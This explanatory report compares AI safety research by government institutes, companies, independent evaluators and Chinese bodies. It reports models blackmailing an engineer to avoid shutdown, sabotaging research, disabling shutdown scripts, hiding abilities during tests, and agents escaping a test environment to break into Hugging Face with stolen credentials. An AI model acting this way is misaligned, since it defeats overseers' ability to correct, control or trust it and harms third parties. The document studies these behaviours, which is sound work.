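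Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that GLM-5.3 is the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's separate hacking index, with a score that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, which puts it level with closed models from January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview. On this index, GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's exploitation results but remained below the level closed models reached in April. The six-to-seven-month estimate is also not evidence that the lag kept shrinking after UK AISI's July analysis, although the two used different tests.

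### Disputes over the tests

Chinese developers rate their models more highly than the institutes do. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but said it was significantly worse on PortBench than even Opus 4.6, which is older than the other two Claude models. Because PortBench is secret, nobody outside CAISI can check whether it is fair.

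CAISI made its disagreement with DeepSeek look larger than it was. It wrote that DeepSeek's own data put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, and contrasted this with its finding that the model was eight months behind. But CFR quotes DeepSeek's technical paper as saying that the model is about "3 to 6 months" behind. The actual dispute is between eight months and three to six, and is partly about which benchmarks to use. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which is a good answer to the suspicion that it picked ones V4 Pro did badly on.

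Some users have objected online that the limit of 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones is unfair to Kimi K3, which uses a lot of tokens and may have run out before it reached its best result. UK AISI partly agrees, and said in July that it had probably underestimated open models slightly because it had not tuned its set-up to them. In other work that summer, UK AISI showed that raising such limits changes how fast frontier capabilities seem to improve. A higher limit would probably help American models too, so its effect on the lag is uncertain.

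CAISI took some care to be fair to the Chinese models. It ran them on its own servers with the settings their developers recommend, and reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check for mistakes. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests it used Z.ai's own prompt; the scores were 5–10% lower without it.

CAISI's comparison of safeguards is more open to criticism. It tested the American models with the extra filters that their developers add for the public, and the Chinese models without any, because people who download a Chinese model get no such filters. Z.ai's own online service might have done better. The results therefore show how risky a self-hosted copy is, but they are a poor guide to how well each company trained its model to refuse. GLM-5.2 still refused most openly malicious hacking requests, and none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. But it refused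 none of CAISI's ten exploit-writing tasks that had no openly malicious purpose.

### Safety research or competitive intelligence?

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the September 2025 evaluation as a contest, saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the centre is also responsible for assessing international competition in AI. Its evaluation therefore covered prices, downloads and how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. But the evaluation also included safety research, and CAISI warned businesses that DeepSeek's agents were easy to hijack.

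The V4 Pro evaluation is the closest to pure competitive intelligence, because it measures ability and price but does not test safeguards or security. The assessment of GLM-5.2 is mostly about hacking, hijacking and misuse, though it also reports that Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value of $65 billion in July 2026. Those figures might interest an investor or a trade official, but they are not evidence of the harm the model could do.

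The joint test of Kimi K3 has the best claim to be safety research. It covered only hacking and safeguards. The institutes published the results four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for releasing the weights, so defenders could learn what the model could do before attackers could download it.

CAISI's measurements show little sign of bias against Chinese models, although it belongs to a government department that wants American companies to win and so has an interest in finding those models weak. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones, but in 2026 it reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks. Its estimate of an eight-month lag is close to Epoch AI's average of seven. UK AISI, which has no role in promoting American industry, used its own tasks and matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability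 to the same American model as CAISI did, Opus 4.6.

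## Safety research in AI companies and independent groups

Most technical AI safety researchers work in companies, nonprofits and universities rather than in the state institutes. The companies can run experiments that no institute can, because they own the models.

### How many people do technical safety work

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical safety research at 67 organisations in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. Another 500 or so people worked on policy, governance and advocacy in 2025.

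McAleese fitted a growth rate of 21% a year to the technical figures, which would give about 730 people by late 2026. The true rate is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that every organisation has always been its present size, which makes the totals for earlier years too high.

McAleese looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made an intuitive guess at how many people there worked on safety. This method works best for a nonprofit that lists its staff. It is likely to miss company employees who publish little or who work on safety only some of the time. For example, McAleese estimated that Google DeepMind had 30 people, but a commenter thought the team had more than 40. Another commenter noticed that McAleese's revisions kept raising the figures for past years, and inferred that the true number for 2025 might be 50–100% higher than the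 estimate, or 900 to 1,200 people.

Broader definitions of the field give much larger numbers. *Safety Research & Resources*, an online reference work, cites an estimate from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, including researchers at universities and large AI companies. ETO's count of about 56,000 safety articles from 2019 to 2024 also implies a much larger field, since McAleese's 600 people would each have had to write more than 15 articles a year to produce them all. Most authors in ETO's data must be academics whom McAleese does not count, working on subjects such as fairness and robustness.

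McAleese sorts the 600 people by research topic, not by type of employer, so any split between companies, nonprofits, universities and institutes is rough. UK AISI says it has over 100 technical staff. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, lists 25 on its website, excluding its leaders. UK AISI is one of the largest employers in the narrow field, and may have more technical staff than Google DeepMind has safety researchers. But even if all of UK AISI's technical staff did safety research full-time, they would make up about a sixth of McAleese's total.

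### Location and funding

The best-known groups are concentrated around San Francisco and London. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and METR and the MATS fellowship are in nearby Berkeley. Google DeepMind and UK AISI are in London. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has also advertised its research jobs in London (*Apollo Research AI safety evals is hiring across evals*). McAleese's count has no totals by city, so it doesn't show what share of the field is in these two areas.

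People also move between these employers. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had previously worked, between them, at Anthropic, UK AISI and Apollo Research. This concentration supports the claim that the US and the UK lead in the narrower field of safety research, but companies and nonprofits account for most of it.

Philanthropists pay for much of the independent work. *Field Building Analysis* puts their total spending on AI safety at $110 million to $130 million in 2024. Judging by press estimates, UK AISI's budget is $80 million to $90 million a year, or perhaps 60–80% of that total.

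The 2024 total is probably out of date, because some individual grants are now very large. Epoch AI's *Support Us* lists $22.7 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announces a similar sum for an independent safety research group.

### What a developer can do with its own model

Outside testers usually give a model tasks and score what it does. A developer can also change the training data, retrain the model and see whether its behaviour improves before release. It can compare checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different stages of training. These experiments can show why a model misbehaves and how to stop it.

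*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a good example of safety research at Anthropic. In 2025, the company put AI models in fictional dilemmas and found that models from across the industry sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic wanted to know why its Claude 4 models were among them.

The researchers considered three explanations: the safety training had accidentally rewarded bad behaviour, the training meant to make Claude more capable had a harmful side effect, or the safety training had gaps. They concluded that gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, but in the dilemmas the model used software tools on its own. In a situation its training had not covered, it seemed to fall back on what it had learned from internet text, including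 science fiction about dangerous AI. It also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The team then trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. They measured how often each version misbehaved, averaged over three tests: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Rate of misbehaviour |
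|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| AI resists temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Same, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| Same, in a larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training the model on examples of good behaviour in dilemmas very similar to the tests had surprisingly little effect. Examples that also explained the choice worked much better. The researchers produced these by telling Claude to think carefully about honesty and rules while it wrote its answers, then deleted those instructions before training.

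In the advice examples, a person has the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. These examples looked least like the tests, but they matched the best result with a twenty-eighth of the text. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. In the final step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and act. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

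In a separate experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In further tests, the benefits of such documents persisted through later rounds of training.

The most worrying result for outside testers concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas resembling the tests. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A tester who ran only the blackmail test could have concluded that the two models were equally safe. Anthropic could interpret the low rate correctly because it knew what was in the training data.

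UK AISI also studies the same kind of behaviour. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company. They tested whether the models would sabotage safety research and could tell a test from real use. Such tests can reveal a problem in a closed model, but the institute cannot retrain the model to find the cause.

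Anthropic's advantage here came from access more than from computing power. Its experiments mostly used small and mid-sized models, and three million tokens is very little training text. An institute could try the same method on an open-weight model, and Anthropic has published much of the recipe. But an institute could not test the method on the next Claude or apply it to that model. Anthropic says it has applied these techniques to every model released since Opus 4.5.

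The study also has the usual weakness of company research. Anthropic designed the training, chose the tests and reported the scores, and nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment on Claude. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of situations and that they do not fully understand why some of the methods work.

### Independent evaluators

METR studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their agents. It accepts no money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers. It has a small contract with the EU's AI Office, and it lists the Audacious Project, several foundations and UK AISI among its funders. UK AISI therefore funds some independent safety research as well as doing its own.

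METR uses the companies' models for free and needs their permission to see anything unreleased. For a report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read their chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. METR says the companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the report but had no editorial control. A company could therefore stop METR from publishing evidence that would persuade a sceptical reader.

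Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue a goal nobody intended. It used to depend heavily on donations, and in 2024 it was still seeking long-term commitments of at least a million a year (Apollo Research, 2024). In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated social purpose. It cited growing market demand for its tests and set up a team to sell safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents (Apollo Research, 2026). The new business makes Apollo less dependent on donors, but AI developers are obvious customers, which creates a possible conflict of interest that METR avoids.

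When a developer cooperates, outsiders can contribute to much the same kind of research as its own staff. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports a joint study with Apollo that found behaviour consistent with scheming in several frontier models and tested an early training method for reducing it.

Apollo Research now argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model is not enough. The paper points out that a model can do harm inside the company developing it long before its release, and that much of the risk depends on how the company monitors it. Models can also recognise a test and behave better during it. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

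An incident in July 2026 strengthened this argument. OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. No test of a finished model could have caught this, because it happened during development. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the exceptions they marked.

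### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Less than three weeks later, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang co-led work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

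OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details. It did not link its decision to METR or to the incident (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

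The researchers gave more specific accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni explained further in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which the department failed to do. She then accidentally opened a sensitive email and reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep models' reasoning readable. He said that senior people at OpenAI knew about this and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. All three denied leaking information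 about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

Outsiders cannot settle who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. The accounts also conflict less than they seem to, because Korbak could have been doing his job in good faith and still have told METR something that OpenAI considered off limits. According to the letter, the company was writing its policies "in real time" during the investigation, so the rules may have been unclear to everyone.

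Either version shows how much an outside evaluator depends on the company. METR's main technical contact was an OpenAI employee, and OpenAI decided what he could share and whether he kept his job. If other staff now fear dismissal, they may tell evaluators less, even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three decisions. No published evidence shows whether this has happened.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

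The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give evaluators much less access. OpenAI did not end the work, and on 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The evaluators were to have access to some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It can sample from checkpoints and read monitoring records. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developer's controls, whether tests can provoke this, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone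 could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception.

Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. Its staff will analyse the internals of models mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the conditions on Apollo's work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers will at least know that something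 is missing.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of groups but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than the access Altman had described. Transluce itself said its access was not comparable to an employee's.

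The disagreement grew in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. If Meinke is right, Apollo may be unable to answer at least two of its four questions, since one training stage reveals little about a model's internal use or its behaviour in tests. The researchers' fear of narrower access would then have been justified, although nobody has shown that the dismissals caused the restriction.

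### Does the research have to be independent?

Critics of company research can point out that a developer profits from appearing safe and chooses which questions its staff study and which results they publish. Readers cannot know how many unfavourable results remain private. This does not make the published work wrong, and some of it is unfavourable to the developer. Anthropic reported that its own models blackmailed people in tests, and Kutasov and colleagues drew attention to a flaw in Sonnet 4.5 that a simple test would have missed. But true findings can give a misleading picture if the company has left out the worst ones.

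Much of the most useful safety research requires access and computing power that AI companies control. This is the usual argument for leaving the work to insiders, and Apollo's case for working inside companies depends on the same point. But companies can grant access to outsiders, and OpenAI has agreed to provide Apollo with checkpoints, training data and computing power. Some research must therefore take place inside companies, but that does not mean only their employees should do it.

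The access that companies give independent groups also weakens the institutes' claim to lead. METR can sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest training run of this kind, and OpenAI has promised Apollo relevant training data, whereas in May 2026 developers were still not telling UK AISI's researchers how the leading models were trained. A company can withdraw a nonprofit's access at any time, but UK AISI's present agreements are no more secure.

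## Safety research and safety institutions in China

In China, universities, state-backed laboratories, a government think tank and a social enterprise share the work of testing frontier models, with no single body doing it as UK AISI does. A national association represents them abroad.

### Who does the research

Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, publishes the most regular count of Chinese work on the risks of advanced AI. Its *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found nearly 15 technical papers a month over the previous six months and named 11 key research groups. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), the July 2026 edition found 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, and 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. Monthly output almost quadrupled in about two years, although this compares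 a six-month average with a single month.

Concordia AI counts a much narrower field than ETO does. At April's rate, its count would reach about 680 papers a year, while ETO's figures imply roughly 2,100 Chinese safety articles in 2024. Concordia AI saw growth that year in several subjects, including unlearning (making a model lose dangerous knowledge), misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, and tests of whether models seek power. UK AISI also works on most of these subjects.

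Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote about one in ten of the papers in the latest count. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes it as a government-backed institution that mainly supports the Chinese AI industry and seeks technical breakthroughs. Safety is not its stated focus, but it built OpenCompass, a widely used platform for evaluating models, and the safety benchmark SALAD-Bench. It both develops AI and judges how dangerous AI is, so it has the same mixed interests as an AI company.

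Tsinghua University is the main academic centre and ranks second in the world for safety articles in ETO's count. Beijing also has an Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Most of its researchers seem to work for other organisations too, so a count of Chinese safety organisations can easily exceed the number of separate teams. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for frontier risks. Of its 21 authors, 20 give the Beijing institute as an affiliation, and 20 list at least two organisations. Yi Zeng, the last author, lists five, including a laboratory for "superalignment" and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

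China has few independent safety research groups. EconoTimes quotes Nick Corvino, who wrote about the field for the newsletter ChinaTalk, as saying that independent safety researchers have "basically no money". No published figure shows how much they receive. To fund them, foreign foundations must register an office in China or send the money through a Chinese partner's bank account. Researchers therefore have good reason to stay in universities and state laboratories.

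Concordia AI is the nearest Chinese equivalent to METR. It runs a platform that independently tests frontier models and tracks their risks over time. In May 2026 its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold.

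### An association in place of an institute

The China AI Safety and Development Association appeared shortly before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes it as the government's apparent equivalent of a safety institute, put forward after other countries' institutes had begun working together without China.

Its Chinese name means "network", which is more accurate than "association". AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the network's official address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, where many of its leading staff also have posts. Its members include Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry.

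UK AISI has its own testers and access to models, whereas in the Chinese association, members such as Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT do the testing. The association's best-documented activity is representing China abroad. At the Paris summit it hosted an official side event on progress in AI technology and its application, according to the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University (2025), so even the association's first appearance was not mainly about safety. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, called its creation a pivotal moment but expected domestic obstacles and geopolitical tension to limit it.

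The Chinese state can get access to models without the association. Rules in force since August 2023 require a company to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. British ministers are still seeking a similar power.

Chinese authorities check AI models for political content, among other risks. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials also use it for political stability. The national standard for generative AI services lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research which found that China's technical standards increasingly include political requirements. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the Chinese state's idea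 of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Censorship tests don't measure whether a model can hack a power station, and most of them fall outside safety research as Western institutes understand it. But a regulator with a legal right to examine models could add tests for such capabilities without the companies' consent.

CAICT's tests are closer to those of the Western institutes. Companies register to have their models assessed. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, shows that CAICT anonymised most of its 2025 results, so a buyer cannot use them to choose a safer model. UK AISI's trends report has the same limitation.

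### Shanghai's yellow and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It resembles the policies in which American companies set out what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Each risk has two thresholds. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a danger the framework treats as intolerable. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can deploy it with routine monitoring. In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control who can use the model. In the red zone, it should suspend development, deployment or both.

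Assessors place a model in a zone by considering together the environment it operates in, the source of the threat, and the capability that would make the harm possible. For example, a model that can write working attack code is less dangerous in a sealed test network than with open internet access. The threat could come from a criminal who misuses the model, or from the model itself if it pursues a goal that nobody gave it.

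The laboratory applied the framework in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which covers Chinese and Western models and seven areas of risk. Concordia AI ran the biological and chemical tests. No model crossed a red line. The table gives the results for six of the areas.

| Area of risk | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Hacking | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model crossed the yellow line |
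| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biology and chemistry | Yellow could not be ruled out for most models |

The biology result is the least certain. The researchers wrote that they would need to study in more detail how an attack might happen before they could say more. The result is still a useful warning, because a developer that cannot rule out a danger already has a reason to add safeguards.

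The hacking result was outdated within nine months, because Claude Mythos Preview had completed UK AISI's simulated attack, The Last Ones. By then the laboratory had made its own tests harder. Version 1.5 of the report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), concentrates on five areas and leaves out biology and chemistry. It adds 17 difficult scenarios to the laboratory's hacking benchmark, PACEbench, and has one set of AI agents attack a system while another finds and patches the flaws.

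These reports are clearly safety research, and they cover scheming and self-replication, which the American institute's mandate does not mention. Their main weakness is that the laboratory lacks early access and tests models that are already available, so its findings usually come too late to change a release. It also sets its own risk thresholds and cannot make another developer stop when a model reaches a red line.

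### The national framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework comes from TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, which works under the guidance of the internet regulator. TC260 has issued a new version every year since 2024.

| Version | Year | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2024 | Risks within AI systems and risks from their use |
| 2.0 | 2025 | Five levels of risk, effects on jobs and ethics, principles for trustworthy AI |
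| 3.0 | 2026 | Separate treatment of agents and robots, and a framework for managing agents |

Version 2.0 introduced a method for grading risk. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five levels, from low to extremely serious. A system's level depends on where and how widely people use it and on how intelligent it is. The same model might rank low as an office translation tool and much higher as an agent that controls a city's water supply. The Shanghai framework instead starts from what a model can do in tests. TC260's approach suits a regulator deciding how strictly to supervise hospitals, banks and chatbots. It is less suited to open-weight models, because the developer cannot know how people will use them.

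Version 2.0 did warn that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered this a significant development because China relies so heavily on open release. But it found the remedy unsatisfying, since TC260 proposed only that developers better assess how flaws spread from one model to others.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, compares closed and open models more directly. Outsiders find it hard to audit the safeguards of a closed model, while users of an open model can remove its safeguards and its developer cannot repair every copy. China's leading companies mostly release open models, so TC260 had no obvious commercial reason to draw attention to the risks of doing so.

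The new version covers loss of control at far greater length, and one of its five principles is to prevent it and keep AI under human control at all times. In a separate box, TC260 describes models that avoided shutdown by altering or disabling the shutdown script, models that hid their abilities when they recognised a test, and models that broke out of a test environment and hacked a real system. The last example matches OpenAI's accident with Hugging Face in July, although TC260 does not name the company. TC260 also warns in the preface that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate and may develop faster than people can foresee or control.

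A Chinese standards committee has included in a national document the case of a model that disables its own shutdown script. Pulling the plug might fail in that case. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing's answer to a rogue AI could be to pull the plug, shut down the internet and arrest whoever was responsible. Some officials may think so, but the committee's document makes this popular account of Chinese thinking look too simple.

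The framework is also industrial policy. TC260 calls innovation the first priority, and its list of supply-chain risks includes other countries' export controls on chips and software. An American reader might reasonably see those controls as a trade dispute, not a safety problem.

The framework is voluntary. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar in Beijing, told Chinese media that regulators can still use this guidance as a yardstick when they supervise companies, according to 华侨网's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). This gives the framework more force than a typical voluntary standard, because a Chinese company that ignores it still needs the regulator's goodwill to launch its next product.

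Some of the same people lead AI safety research and standards-setting in China. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, and the vice-chairs come from CAICT, the police ministry's research institute and two cybersecurity bodies, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. Because Zhou holds both positions, the laboratory's findings can more easily inform national standards. At the working group's first meeting, he called for anticipating frontier risks and for countries to recognise one another's test results.

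### What developers publish about their tests

Chinese companies publish very little about the safety of individual models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could find published safety results for only 31 of them (3.6%), and nine of those had results at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

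The percentage exaggerates the problem somewhat. The nine companies released an average of 95 models each, so many must be small or specialised variants that would not need a full safety report. Counting only each company's strongest model would be more informative. The figures also have no American equivalent, and the companies may have run tests that they kept private. But only nine models had published results by launch, which is very few whichever total is used for comparison.

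The best-known comparison across countries is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The institute is an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI came first with C+, followed by Google DeepMind with C. The three Chinese companies (Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba) and two American ones (xAI and Meta) all received a D or D-, so the gap between the top three and the rest is clearer than any gap between the US and China.

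The index covers risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. In several of these areas, companies get credit for publishing documents such as a policy on dangerous capabilities or a whistleblowing procedure. American companies developed many of these practices, partly because no federal law specified what they had to do. In the July 2025 edition, the institute acknowledged the difficulty of judging Chinese companies by these practices, noting that self-governance and information sharing are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture and that China already regulates advanced AI.

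The index's criteria favour Western forms of disclosure, so it would underrate the safety of products from a Chinese company that passed demanding government tests in private. It is a fairer measure of safety leadership, because other researchers cannot learn from test results they never see. China's mandatory assessments also focus heavily on content, so they are a poor substitute for published tests of hacking or biological risk.

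A similar gap in safety frameworks may be starting to close. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that twelve developers, none of them Chinese, had published policies for managing severe risks. In November 2026, three employees of Z.ai and five of Concordia AI produced a framework for models whose weights anyone can download (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). Z.ai had already delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 that summer. Concordia AI's newsletter reported in October that ByteDance had set up a safety department and that Moonshot had curbed Kimi's use for cyberattacks.

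### Official warnings and a promised law

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, posted online an essay on the global governance of AI, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing, 2026). Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

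*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. It also cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

The warning is one sentence in a long essay, between mentions of algorithmic errors in war and the need for countries to cooperate. Qing's proposals are very mild compared with the danger described. They include sharing tools for detecting risks, leaving room for companies to experiment, and starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health. The essay does not propose slowing development, and it criticises countries that justify export controls on national security grounds.

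*Qiushi*'s website had published a commentary on losing control of AI in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In the commentary, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, Zhong (2026) described the break-in accurately and gave the views of both Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that AI will escape control, and Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears are exaggerated. Zhong then blamed the break-in on America's lack of attention to safety. Chinese officials can use the risk to criticise a rival and still take it seriously.

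The Chinese government appears to accept that humans could lose control of AI but to reject a slowdown as the remedy, perhaps because a slowdown would preserve the American lead. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown in September, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). That same month, Xi Jinping said during a visit to Washington that AI must stay under human control, and the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents.

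Chinese institutions do not all consider the risk urgent. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that very advanced AI could escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. China's 2025 emergency plan, however, puts AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* infers from this that officials think AI could soon cause mass casualties. The plan is weak evidence for that, since emergency plans also have to cover unlikely events.

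Binding rules may follow. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the news site Ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. Framework 3.0 already divides its guidance in roughly this way, with separate chapters for developing a model, building it into a product, running the product and using it, so legislators could turn existing guidance into requirements. They could also build on the AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law (*AI Safety in China #23*). But the agency's statement is not a draft law, and it leaves open whether the law would require tests for dangerous capabilities or mostly extend the existing controls on content.

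### Follower or undercounted?

One view is that China follows Western safety research. An older forum post, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, reports that Chinese forums on AI safety consisted mostly of expatriates and people abroad who repeated or translated Western ideas. This is weak evidence about research, because few Chinese professors would discuss their work on an English-language forum. Better evidence is that the 2025 report from Shanghai AI Laboratory cites UK AISI's evaluation software, Inspect, and that OpenCompass includes safety benchmarks that other groups created. Anthropic also published its first policy on dangerous capabilities almost two years before the Shanghai framework appeared.

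The opposing view is that English-language sources miss much of China's work, as ETO's database does. The gap is probably largest for standards, government tests and policy research, which Chinese institutions publish for Chinese readers. It is probably smaller for technical work on frontier models, because Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing institute both publish such work in English.

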